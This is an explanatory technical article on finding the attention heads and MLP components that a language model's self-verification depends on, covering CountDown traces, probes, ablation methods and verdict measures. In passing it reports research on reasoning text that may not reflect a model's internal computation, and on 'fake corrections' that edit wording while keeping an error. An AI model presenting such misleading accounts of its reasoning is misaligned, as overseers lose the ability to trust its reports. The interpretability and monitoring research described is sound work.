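# Finding the attention heads and MLP components a language model needs to verify its own reasoning

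## What self-verification is and which parts of a model could carry it out

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they often try something and then state whether it worked. Self-verification is a model's judgement, made while it is still generating text, of whether its own attempt or step is correct. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal computations of trained networks, want to know which components this judgement depends on. They usually remove a component, or replace its activity with activity recorded on another input, and measure how this affects the judgement.

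The number game CountDown gives a simple example. The player has to reach a target from a few given numbers, using the four basic arithmetic operations and each number at most once. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on this game by reinforcement learning. Given the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and the target 28, their model makes five attempts.

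| Attempt | Result the model writes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 40 − 14 − 20 | −10 | (not 28) |
| 40 − 14 + 20 | 46 | (not 28) |
| 40 + 14 − 20 | 34 | (not 28) |
| 40 + 14 + 20 | 74 | (not 28) |
| 40 × 14 / 20 | 28 | (this works) |

The verdict token is the token that states the judgement, which is "not" in the first four rows and "this" in the last. The attempts all have much the same form up to the opening bracket, so the difference between the last verdict and the others has to come from the numbers. The question is which parts of the model produced that verdict.

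In the first row, the model miscalculates 40 − 14 − 20, which is 6, but its verdict is still right because neither 6 nor the number it wrote is 28. In another trace that Lee and colleagues print, the target is 46 and the model tries 87 − 38 − 3, which is exactly 46, but it miscalculates the result as 113 and writes "(not 46)". That verdict is right for the number the model wrote but wrong for the true value of the expression. One trace is only weak evidence, but it is consistent with a check that compares the written result with the target without redoing the arithmetic.

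Self-verification is of practical interest for monitoring. Overseers would like to read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but Lee and colleagues point to a growing body of work suggesting that the writing does not faithfully reflect the computation behind it. *How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems*, a study of two open models on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, describes a debate over whether the content of such reasoning has any causal effect on performance, and identifies self-verification as one of the steps that guide the outcome of problem solving. If a written "(this works)" can differ from the model's internal verdict, a monitor might do better to read the internal signal. That first requires finding which internal signal the verdict depends on.

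### What counts as checking

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025), which also used CountDown, distinguishes verification from three similar behaviours: backtracking (giving up a failing approach), setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. The labelling instructions in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), a report on training a reasoning model, define verification more narrowly, as only comparing an already computed result with a known condition. Changing course after a failed comparison counts as backtracking. By that rule, "(not 28)" is verification but the new attempt after it is not.

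A model that solves problems well may still be bad at checking solutions. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models short word problems with worked solutions, some of them wrong. All four models could complete the sums correctly every time, but they had great difficulty rejecting a solution with the same wrong number in the equation and the final answer. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) treats verification as a skill to train in its own right, and the trained model could also assess solutions from other models.

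A model can also check its answers without writing a verdict. Late in reinforcement learning on CountDown, Gandhi and colleagues saw a Qwen model stop writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and instead try candidates until one hit the target. Some part of the model must still detect success, since the model stops when it hits the target, but there is no verdict token at which to measure this.

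Reports on reasoning models often count the word "wait" as a sign of reflection, but it is weak evidence that a model is checking its work. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from models that did not use the word. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet "wait" remained almost absent in 17 of the runs. The paper also tested a version of the open model OLMo-3 that does use the word, by planting an arithmetic error in a series of correct steps and letting the model continue. "Wait" was more common after an error, appearing within two sentences after 73.7% of the passages that contained one, but it also appeared after 25.4% of the passages without an error.

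Part of the trouble is that models use "wait" for several purposes. *Oops, Wait* (2026) separates uses that come before the probability of the answer jumps, when the model is still reworking its approach, from uses after the jump, when it double-checks or restates a solution it already has. Double-checking seldom changes the answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) extracted successive candidate answers from the reasoning of eight models. Over 90% of the reflections after a first answer left the answer unchanged, and the share that turned a wrong answer into a right one was mostly below 2%. The 90% figure combines two outcomes, though. A model that re-examines a correct answer and keeps it may have checked well, whereas one that keeps a wrong answer has either failed to check or checked badly.

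An outside verifier is a separate procedure that grades the text a model produces. Liang, Li and colleagues give reward models, language models acting as judges and majority voting among samples as examples in *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. Such a verifier can be accurate without revealing anything about how the model that wrote the solution arrived at its own verdict.

Verification also differs in what the model checks against. In CountDown, the target is in the prompt, so the model only needs to compare two numbers in the context. Lee and colleagues call this context-based verification, and they call checking that requires general knowledge from training prior-based. The word problems of Bertolazzi and colleagues include both kinds. If a solution states that 5 + 8 = 13 and concludes that Jane has 16 apples, comparing the two written numbers reveals the mistake. If it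 states that 5 + 8 = 16 and concludes that she has 16, the numbers match, and the model needs knowledge of addition to find the mistake. Lee and colleagues speculate that both kinds of checking use similar internal signals, but their experiments cover only the context-based kind.

### The parts of a transformer

The models in these experiments are transformers, stacks of layers that process text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or digits). At each token position the model maintains a vector, a long list of numbers, which runs through all the layers. This is the residual stream. A layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result:

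```
u     = h_in + (sum of the outputs of the layer's attention heads)
h_out = u + MLP(u)
```

Here h_in is the vector as it enters the layer and h_out the vector as it leaves. Both lines omit the normalisation steps that rescale the vector before it enters a component. After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are then converted into probabilities for the next token. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) stresses that this vector is the unembedding's only input. Everything that favours "this" over "not" must therefore end up in it. Because the vector is a running sum, researchers can examine what any component added and what happens without it.

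An attention head moves information between positions. At the position i where the model is about to write, the head computes a match score with each position j up to and including i, and a softmax turns the scores into weights A_ij that add up to 1:

```
A_ij        = softmax over j of (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j)
output at i = sum over j of A_ij W_O W_V x_j
```

The weights are the head's attention pattern. The matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head takes from each position and writes into the residual stream at i. If, just before the verdict, a head puts 0.7 of its weight on the target number in the prompt, its output will usually be mostly a transformed copy of the vectors at that number. The pattern shows where the information came from but not what the head wrote, because W_O W_V may pass on the number's value, its position in the sentence, or almost nothing.

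The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. The version in Lee and colleagues' model is gated, meaning that it multiplies two projections of its input x, entry by entry, to get a list of activations m:

```
m      = SiLU(W_gate x) times W_up x
MLP(x) = sum over j of m_j v_j
```

Each m_j is the activation of one MLP neuron, a single number. Each v_j is that neuron's output vector, which stays fixed after training. Lee and colleagues call these GLU-out vectors, after the gated linear unit. The MLP multiplies the vector by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so a negative activation reverses the vector's direction. The function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^−z) leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns negative inputs into small negative numbers, never lower than about −0.28. If the gate value is −1 and the value it multiplies is 2, the activation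 is −0.27 × 2 = −0.54, so a neuron with a negative gate value can still contribute a little.

MLPs never mix positions, so a context-based check needs at least one attention head to bring the target and the result of the attempt together. Without experiments, it is harder to tell which head does this and which position it reads from. By the fifth attempt in the trace above, the number 28 appears in the prompt and in four earlier verdicts, and a head could pick it up from any of those places. MLP neurons at the position of the verdict could then respond to the match and add vectors that raise the logit of "this". Lee and colleagues' model has 576 attention heads and, going by the percentages they report, about 400,000 MLP neurons, so there are many candidates for both roles.

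### Information in a state and its use

The logit lens is a way to inspect the residual stream in mid-computation using little compute. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) traces it to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist. The method applies the unembedding to the vector at an intermediate layer, as though the model ended there, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Lee and colleagues did this on 300 samples at the position just before the verdict. In the last few layers, tokens such as "SUCCESS", "yes" and "bingo" appeared for correct attempts, and Chinese tokens meaning "does not conform" or "incompatible" appeared for wrong ones.

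The logit lens can only reveal information along directions that the unembedding reads, whereas a linear probe can learn other directions. A linear probe is a classifier trained on stored vectors. For a yes-or-no question, it learns a direction w and answers yes when the product w · x exceeds a threshold. Lee and colleagues trained one per layer on 327,680 vectors, with the labels "this" and "not", and accuracy mostly stayed above 90% after the first few layers. That accuracy is less impressive if one label is much more common than the other. In the trace above, a classifier that always answered "not" would be right four times out of five.

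Even a perfect probe shows only that information is available in a representation, not that it has a causal role in the model's output, a distinction that *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes as well established. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) gives a geometric reason for this gap. A probe gets its direction from the labels, while the model's choice between two answers depends only on the difference between their rows in the unembedding. Suppose a final state has two coordinates, the first records whether the attempt is correct, and the choice between "this" and "not" depends only on the second. A probe can then recover correctness without error, but changing the first coordinate would not change the verdict.

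Real models show gaps of this sort. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer with 73.9% accuracy on trials where the model had just given a wrong one, 37 times chance. In the models Bertolazzi and colleagues studied, the problem seems to be timing, because a probe finds the correct sum only in the higher layers, after the middle layers where their analysis places the check. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) stopped a model early whenever a probe indicated that its current answer was probably correct. This saved up to 24% of the tokens without reducing accuracy, which suggests that the model had not efficiently used the same information.

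*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse mismatch in vision models that count objects, where some middle-layer positions influenced the answer although a probe could barely read the count from them. *COMPASS* (2026), a method for locating attention heads that carry a signal of correctness to the output, found that many heads encode correctness but very few have a causal effect on the answer. Probing heads for the verdict would therefore be a poor way to identify the ones that produce it.

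### Necessity and sufficiency

Researchers have to intervene on a model to establish that it uses a component for a behaviour. An intervention can support the claim that a component is necessary or that a set of components is sufficient. A component is necessary if removing it alone destroys the behaviour. A set is sufficient if it preserves or restores the behaviour when researchers remove or corrupt the other components.

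Imagine a model in which only two heads, A and B, detect that an attempt matches the target. Each adds 1 to a total when it does, and the model writes "this" if the total reaches some threshold. For a correct attempt, the verdict depends on the threshold and on which heads still work:

| Heads still working | Threshold of 1 | Threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | this | this |
| A only | this | not |
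| B only | this | not |
| neither | not | not |

With a threshold of 1, either head is sufficient, so neither is necessary. A researcher who removes heads one at a time will see no effect and may wrongly conclude that neither takes part in checking. With a threshold of 2, each head is necessary but not sufficient alone. Removing A then breaks the check, which shows that checking depends on A but doesn't show that it also depends on B.

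Lee and colleagues describe the heads they found as a necessary component of a potentially larger verification circuit, where a circuit is the part of the network's computation responsible for a behaviour. Bertolazzi and colleagues make a different claim, which neither implies the first nor follows from it. They claim that sets of connections making up less than 0.1% of the total in each model are sufficient to reproduce nearly all of its preference between "valid" and "invalid".

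Necessity and sufficiency are easy to confuse. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) set out to test whether a group of attention heads in a small model was both necessary and sufficient for the model's sensitivity to negation. Removing the heads weakened that sensitivity, which is evidence that they are necessary. If they were also sufficient, putting recorded activations back into them should have restored it. Instead, the score moved even further from normal, apparently because the activations carried information from affirmative sentences. The paper takes this result as confirmation that the heads are causally responsible. They may well be, but failing to restore the behaviour is not evidence that they are sufficient.

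## Choosing a task and a measure of verification

To find the components that checking depends on, researchers need a task on which they can tell whether a model still checks after they intervene. The verdict should come at a known position, so that they know where to intervene and which token to measure. They also need an independent way to decide which attempts the model should accept. The intact model must already check well, because removing a component cannot destroy an ability that the model lacks.

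The word problems used by Bertolazzi and colleagues illustrate the last requirement. When the same wrong sum appeared in the equation and in the final answer, their four models correctly judged both the faulty solution and its correct version in only about 3% to 41% of cases, depending on the model. Removing components from the weakest model would reveal little about how it detects such errors, because it rarely detects them.

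Ground truth can also be ambiguous. In the CountDown trace where the model miscalculated, its verdict was right for the number it wrote but wrong for the expression's true value. A study of how the model compares its result with the target should judge the verdict against the written number, because otherwise arithmetic errors will count as failures of checking.

### Training a model into a fixed format

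Lee and colleagues trained their CountDown model from Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with about three billion parameters, using DeepSeek's R1-Zero recipe. In this recipe, a model learns by reinforcement learning without first imitating worked solutions. Each problem had three or four numbers and a target. The model earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning between tags that separate it from the answer.

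Neither reward was given for the verdicts, but training put some indirect pressure on the model to check accurately. A model that accepts a wrong attempt submits a wrong equation, and one that rejects a correct attempt keeps searching and may reach the 1,024-token limit.

Reinforcement learning also tends to make a model's outputs less varied, an effect called mode collapse. This is usually a drawback, but Lee and colleagues made use of it. Their model came to write every trace in the same style as the example with the target 28, so a short program can find each verdict and the position just before it. The model also judges attempts it has just made, which is the behaviour under study.

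The main drawback is that researchers don't control the attempts. A correct attempt normally ends the search, so it comes last, after a larger number of wrong ones. Correct and wrong attempts may also differ in their numbers and operations. A component whose activity rises towards the end of a trace could therefore be mistaken for one that detects correct answers.

The fixed format is also specific to this one model. To repeat their experiments on the original Qwen model and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, Lee and colleagues had to put five worked examples in the prompt. Both models then followed the format, but sometimes stopped following it once the researchers intervened.

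### Matched pairs of arithmetic problems

Bertolazzi and colleagues wrote the solutions themselves. Each prompt asks whether a piece of reasoning contains mistakes, gives a short addition problem with a solution, and ends with "The above reasoning is". The model's next token is its verdict. A pair of prompts might contain these solutions:

| Version | Equation | Conclusion | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
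| Without an error | 5 + 8 = 13 | Jane has 13 apples | valid |
| With an error in the equation | 5 + 8 = 16 | Jane has 13 apples | invalid |

Other pairs have the error in the conclusion. The correct sum and the wrong number are always between 10 and 19, and every name, object and verb that fills a gap in the template is a single token. The two prompts therefore have the same length and matching elements at each position, so researchers can swap activations between them. There were eight templates, with 6,000 pairs for each template and type of error.

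A pair counted as correct only if the model accepted the sound solution and rejected the faulty one. A model that always answers "valid" would therefore be right on half of the individual prompts but get no pairs correct.

| Model | Correct pairs, error in the equation | Correct pairs, error in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% |
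| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% |
| Phi-3-Mini-3.8B | 89.5% | 89.4% |

These are averages over the eight templates. For Phi-3-Mini, the standard deviation across templates was about 27 points, so the model must have failed most pairs from at least one template. Before searching for components, Bertolazzi and colleagues discarded all pairs that a model got wrong. This guarantees a working check to study, but it also means the findings describe each model only on pairs it got right. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, that excludes about two pairs in five.

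Templates give tight control, but the models judge text that someone else wrote, after an explicit request to look for mistakes. Strictly speaking, this is error detection rather than self-verification. A model may well use the same components to check its own attempts, but experiments with these templates cannot show that it does.

### Free-form reasoning labelled by a judge

Ordinary reasoning models check many things besides sums, and in no fixed format. To study these checks, researchers can let a model reason freely and have a stronger model label the result. Long, Jiang and colleagues did this in *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) for four open models on competition mathematics. They split each trace at line breaks and asked GPT-5 which steps reflected on earlier reasoning. GPT-5 then sorted these steps into "rethinks", which change the approach, and "rechecks", which test an earlier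 result. It also labelled rechecks as corrective if they exposed and repaired an error, and as confirmatory if the result stayed the same.

GPT-5's labels were fairly reliable. A human expert independently labelled 1,000 of the reflective steps and agreed with GPT-5 on 88.7% of them. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.81. GPT-5 gave the same label to 47 of the 54 steps that the expert labelled as corrective rechecks.

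Rejections are rare, as those 54 cases suggest. Long and colleagues found that about 85% to 95% of rechecks only confirm what the model already had, so a researcher who needs several hundred rejected steps would have to collect thousands of rechecks.

The confirmatory label combines successful and failed checks, as do the unchanged answers that Kang and colleagues counted. GPT-5 was instructed to apply the label whether a recheck confirmed a correct result or missed a real error. A study of verification would need an additional label for whether the earlier step was right.

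Even when a model writes a correction, it may not have fixed the error. In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) inserted prompts into a Qwen3-8B model's reasoning to tell it that it had made an error. The model sometimes made what they call a fake correction, editing the text superficially but continuing to reason from the error. This happened in 32.4% of cases during the first solution and 64.2% during later solutions. A judge that looked only at the wording of the correction would mislabel these cases.

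Free-form checks also lack an obvious verdict token. "Let me check" marks where a check begins, but the judgement may come several sentences later, or the model may continue with the result without stating a judgement. Of these materials, free-form traces are the closest to how people use reasoning models, and they include checks that need general knowledge. But a fixed format or matched prompts are much easier to work with for a first search through hundreds of attention heads.

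### Measuring the verdict

The simplest measure is the probability of the verdict token, such as the probability of "this" after the opening bracket. Its weakness is that equal changes inside the model can produce very unequal changes in probability. Researchers therefore often use the logit difference, D, which is the logit of one verdict token minus that of its opposite:

```
D         = logit("this") − logit("not")
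P("this") = 1 / (1 + e^−D)
```

The second line holds when the model gives almost no probability to any other token. Suppose a component adds 2 to D. If D was −1, the probability of "this" rises from 27% to 73%. If D was already 4, it rises only from 98.2% to 99.8%. The component has the same effect on D in both cases, but the change in probability would make it appear almost irrelevant in the second. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) also notes that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points. It generally recommends continuous measures, but describes accuracy as a good fit for confirming a result after the search.

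The choice of measure can affect which parts of a model seem important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) studied how GPT-2 XL recalls facts and found that the last token of a sentence's subject seemed much more important when effects were measured by probability than by logit difference.

Some verdicts have more than two possible wordings. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studies models that state how sure they are. There were ten possible answers, and the study measured the logit of the original answer minus the average logit of the other nine. A study of free-form checking could treat "correct", "works" and "wrong" in a similar way.

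Bertolazzi and colleagues also use the logit difference to score circuits. To measure faithfulness, they divide the circuit's logit difference by the full model's and average the result over pairs. If the logit for "invalid" exceeds the logit for "valid" by 4 in the full model and by 3 in the circuit alone, faithfulness is 75%.

Lee and colleagues' main measure is the intervention success rate. They let the model generate 100 tokens and switch off the chosen components each time it is about to give a verdict. The rate is the percentage of cases in which the model finds a solution within those 100 tokens but fails to validate it. "Success" means that the researchers broke the check, so a high rate means that the model does badly.

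Two further categories cover irregular outcomes. In a partial success, the model marks a correct attempt as wrong but then declares that it has found the solution. For example, the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works" after rejecting that attempt. In an out-of-range result, the text no longer follows the CountDown format. Lee and colleagues added this category for the models that learned the format from examples in the prompt.

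A partial success shows that the intervention changed one verdict token, but the model could still recognise the solution a few words later. If partial successes count towards the total, a success rate near 100% does not mean the model has lost the ability to check its solution. Out-of-range results need their own category because a model that writes nonsense also fails to validate its solution.

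### Lost discrimination or a shifted threshold

The most serious trap in measuring verification comes from testing only correct attempts. Suppose that a researcher ablates a component and counts how often the model accepts an attempt. The counts below are invented:

| | Correct attempts accepted | Wrong attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 98 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| After ablation | 2 of 100 | 2 of 100 |

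After the ablation, acceptance of correct attempts fell from 98 to 2. Results on correct attempts alone can't distinguish between two explanations for this fall. The model may have lost the ability to tell correct attempts from incorrect ones, or it may still have that ability but require so much evidence that it rejects nearly everything. In the second case, the component affects how readily the model outputs "this works" and need not carry any information about whether the attempt is correct.

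Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, separates these possibilities. Sensitivity is how well a judge distinguishes the two kinds of case, and the criterion is how much evidence the judge requires before saying yes. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply it to models deciding whether to act. In one test, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but gemma-2-9b rarely called a tool even when it should have, and Phi-3.5-mini called one on most examples. Their formulas use the hit rate H, which here is the share of correct attempts that the model accepts, and the false-alarm rate FA, the share of wrong attempts that it accepts:

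```
sensitivity d' = z(H) − z(FA)
criterion   c  = −½ (z(H) + z(FA))
```

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.98) is about 2.05. The invented counts give a sensitivity of 4.1 and a criterion of 0 before ablation, and a sensitivity of 0 and a criterion of 2.05 after it. Both quantities depend on FA, so a researcher couldn't calculate either without the wrong attempts.

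These numbers suggest that the model can no longer tell correct attempts from wrong ones, but they depend heavily on the two wrong attempts it accepted. If only the threshold had moved, the formulas would predict almost no accepted wrong attempts, and a sample of 100 is too small to distinguish 2 from 0 reliably. The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally for correct and wrong attempts. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found that this assumption failed for all three language models in a large test of factual judgements.

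The logit difference gives a better answer, because it varies even when the model rejects everything. In this second invented example, there are two correct and two wrong attempts, and the model accepts an attempt when D is above zero:

| | D for correct attempts | D for wrong attempts | Accepted | Pairs with the correct attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 5, 3 | −3, −5 | both correct ones | 4 of 4 |
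| After: shifted threshold | −1, −3 | −9, −11 | none | 4 of 4 |
| After: lost discrimination | −3, −6 | −4, −5 | none | 2 of 4 |

The last column compares each correct attempt with each wrong one. In the shifted-threshold case, the ablation has subtracted 6 from every value, so the correct attempts still have higher values than the wrong ones, and adding 6 back would restore every verdict. In the lost-discrimination case, correct attempts have the higher value only half the time, as expected by chance, and adding a constant could not restore the verdicts.

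The share of such pairs in the right order is the AUROC, a common measure of sensitivity. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. The AUROC does not depend on where the threshold lies and, unlike the formula for d', does not assume equal variance.

Real models can differ in this way while giving nearly the same answers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes a pilot study in which four commercial models judged whether people or AI systems had written short German chat messages. All four labeled at most 16% of the AI-written messages as AI-written, but their confidence ratings differed. Across five versions of the prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 had AUROC values from 0.69 to 0.90, so its ratings separated AI-written from human-written messages moderately to well, even though it almost always missed the AI-written ones. GPT-5.4-mini's values ranged from 0.20 to 0.34,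 well below chance.

If the AUROC fell below chance after an ablation, to 0.2 for example, the verdict would still depend on whether the attempt was correct, but in reverse. A preference for one answer would not explain this because, as Laubrock points out, it shifts all cases alike and cannot put them in the wrong order. An AUROC of 0.5 would show only that information about correctness no longer reaches the verdict, and a probe might still find that information elsewhere in the model.

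In all 300 of Lee and colleagues' test cases, the intact model had found a correct solution and validated it. Wrong attempts also occur along the way, but the intervention success rate doesn't measure the model's verdicts on them. When ablating a few attention heads brings the rate close to 100%, that is good evidence that the model needs those heads to accept a correct attempt, but the rate by itself can't show that the model needs them to tell correct attempts from wrong ones.

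The measure can also miss a component that verification depends on. If ablating a component made the model accept every attempt, the model could no longer tell correct attempts from incorrect ones. It would still validate all 300 solutions, however, so the intervention success rate would be zero and a search guided by this rate would pass over the component.

A better test would add wrong attempts that resemble the correct ones. If the target is 28, a written result of 74 is easy to reject, and a model with a damaged check might still reject it while confusing 28 with 27 or 82. Dong and colleagues' design suggests a way to match cases more closely. They ask about using the same tool in a situation it would improve and in one it would make worse, such as a humidifier in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one. If a model ignores the situation, the gap between its "Yes" and "No" logits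 is the same in both cases. A model that is merely biased toward acting may answer "Yes" both times, but its gap is still larger where the action is warranted.

In CountDown, the equivalent would be to keep an attempt that ends in 28 and change the target in the prompt from 28 to 34, which makes the attempt wrong without changing its text. The researcher would also have to change the earlier verdicts from "(not 28)" to "(not 34)" and check that no earlier attempt reached 34, since the old trace would otherwise contradict the new target.

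### Checking that other abilities survive

An ablation may also disrupt verdicts by damaging the model more generally. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026), researchers set the outputs of selected attention heads to zero during mathematical reasoning. Some responses still resembled reasoning but never reached the phrase "The answer is". Others mixed in quantities from a worked example in the prompt. With bare equations, the model sometimes copied an operand, wrote a malformed number or got the sum wrong. A researcher who recorded only whether a valid verdict appeared would have mistaken several of these failures for a loss of checking.

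Lee and colleagues switch components off only when a verdict is due, after the model has written the result of that attempt, so the intervention cannot affect that result. Their success rate also requires the model to have found a solution, so a model that could no longer do the arithmetic would not count as a success. Neither precaution shows that the attempts after the first altered verdict are as good as before.

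Researchers can compare the share of written results that are arithmetically correct before and after the ablation, along with the share of outputs that still follow the format. They can also add up the probabilities of "this" and "not". If the total falls from nearly 1 to 0.1, the logit difference compares two tokens that the model would rarely write. In CountDown, a rejection repeats the target, so researchers can also check whether the model repeats it correctly. A model that writes "(not 46)" when the target is 28 has lost track of the target, which is a different fault from failing to compare two numbers.

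Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads helps show whether the damage is specific to the selected heads. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) made this comparison on true-or-false logic problems, reporting both accuracy and the change in the gap between the probabilities of "True" and "False". In the Qwen3 models, removing heads with an identified role reduced accuracy much more than removing random heads did. The Mistral model deteriorated sharply in both conditions, so a drop in its accuracy is weak evidence of what the selected heads do.

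## Ways to remove a component and what each removal shows

To ablate a component, researchers run the model as usual but replace the component's output with a value that carries no information about the current input. Many values qualify, and the same head can look essential under one replacement and dispensable under another.

### Four replacement values

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the common ways to remove a component and proposes a new one, optimal ablation. In the formulas below, A(x) is the component's normal output on input x, M(x) is the intact model's output, and M(x, a) is the model's output when a replaces A(x).

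```
zero ablation:      a = 0
mean ablation:      a = average of A(x') over a set of reference inputs x'
resample ablation:  a = A(x') for one reference input x' drawn at random
optimal ablation:   a = the constant that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))
```

The reference inputs usually come from the task under study. The loss L measures how far the ablated model's output is from the intact model's. Li and Janson average this loss over inputs and call the result the ablation loss gap. A larger gap means the ablation did more damage.

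None of the four values depends on x, so each method deletes everything the component computed about the current input. Activation patching from a closely matched prompt deletes less because the two prompts share most of their content.

Zero ablation is the simplest method, but it also deletes any part of the output that is the same for every input. Suppose a head adds 10 to the logit difference D on every attempt, then adds 1 more if the attempt is correct or subtracts 1 if it is wrong. The rest of the model contributes −8 to D for correct attempts and −12 for wrong ones, because other heads also detect correct attempts. The model accepts an attempt when D is above zero.

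| | Head's output | D for a correct attempt | D for a wrong attempt | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 11 or 9 | 3 | −3 | both right |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −8 | −12 | rejects both |
| Mean ablation | 10 | 2 | −2 | both right |
| Resampled from a correct attempt | 11 | 3 | −1 | both right |
| Resampled from a wrong attempt | 9 | 1 | −3 | both right |

Zero and mean ablation delete the same information, and both reduce the gap between the two values of D from 6 to 4. But zeroing also removes the constant 10, which shifts the threshold so far that the model rejects everything. A researcher who zeroed the head and tested only correct attempts would wrongly conclude that checking depends on the head, when the model can still check after mean ablation.

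Resampling can have a larger effect than mean ablation. Replacing the head's output on a correct attempt with its output on a wrong one lowers D by 2, compared with 1 under mean ablation, because resampling removes the head's information about the correct attempt and also adds evidence against it.

The optimal constant in this example is also 10 if half the attempts are correct. If a researcher used only correct attempts, the mean and the optimal constant would both be 11, and D for a correct attempt would stay at 3 however much the model depended on the head. Wrong attempts are more common in CountDown traces. With four wrong attempts for each correct one, the mean would be 9.4, which lowers every D by 0.6 compared with a balanced mean. Averaging over equal numbers of correct and wrong attempts is therefore safest.

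### Why unnatural values can overstate necessity

In the example, the head's output only adds to D. In a real model, later heads and MLPs also take that output as input, and training has adapted them only to the values the head normally produces. Li and Janson therefore distinguish two ways a replacement can harm performance. Deletion is the loss of information the model was using, and spoofing is the harm from what the new value introduces.

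Spoofing can happen in two ways. First, the new value may make the model treat the input as a different one. For example, if a head normally carries the target 28 and a researcher inserts its output from a puzzle with the target 34, the model may compare 28 with 34 and reject a correct attempt. Second, the new value may conflict with the rest of the residual stream in a way that never occurred in training, which may make later activations incoherent.

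The second kind makes zero ablation hard to interpret. Setting a head's output to zero can disrupt a later component that does the checking, even if the head itself has nothing to do with checking. For example, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a pruned model needed to keep more components to perform well when the removed ones were replaced with zeros than when they were replaced with means. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, zeroed whole layers to study how models represent uncertainty. They warn that zeroing an MLP layer near the start or end of the network can sometimes leave the model barely able to write coherent text.

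Replacing a component's output with its mean can also produce a value the component never outputs. The head in the example outputs 11 or 9, never the mean of 10. This is harmless when the model only adds the outputs up, but a nonlinear MLP could respond to 10 differently than it does to 9 or 11.

Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss, which reduces spoofing as far as a constant can. Li and Janson prove that no other replacement independent of the input gives a smaller loss gap. Let g(a) be the average loss when the constant a replaces the output. If a method draws its replacement at random, independently of the input, its average loss is the average of g over the values it draws, which can't be lower than g at the optimal constant. Neither replacement contains information about the input, so any extra loss under the other method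 must come from spoofing.

That extra damage can be large. Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small one at a time on indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. For the median component, the loss gap under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the gap under zero ablation, 17.7% of the gap under resampling and 33.0% of the gap under mean ablation. By this measure, most of a typical component's apparent importance came from the replacement value.

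Positive and negative results from zero ablation therefore deserve different weight. If zeroing a head leaves the loss almost unchanged, the optimal loss gap must be at least as small, so the model doesn't need that head while its other components are intact. If zeroing destroys the verdict, the cause may be lost information, a lost constant or a disrupted later layer. Lee and colleagues zero both heads and neurons, so repeating their ablations with mean activations over correct and wrong attempts in place of zeros would show how much of the effect comes from lost information.

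The drawback of optimal ablation is the computation it requires. Researchers have to find the constant by gradient descent, and the best constant for one head depends on which other components they have ablated. A search that adds or removes components step by step would require fitting the constants again for every candidate set. Li and Janson consider this intractable, so they fit the constants and choose the components at the same time.

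### Comparisons on a shared benchmark

*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compared three kinds of replacement in a search for circuits: means, optimal constants, and counterfactual values from a matched prompt, as in activation patching. The search ranked connections between components by a gradient-based estimate of each connection's effect. The comparison did not include zero ablation.

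Their main score measures how far a circuit's faithfulness is from that of the full model, across circuits of many sizes. Zero is the best possible score. These are the results for the tasks and models on which they tested all three:

| Task and model | Mean | Optimal | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
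| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

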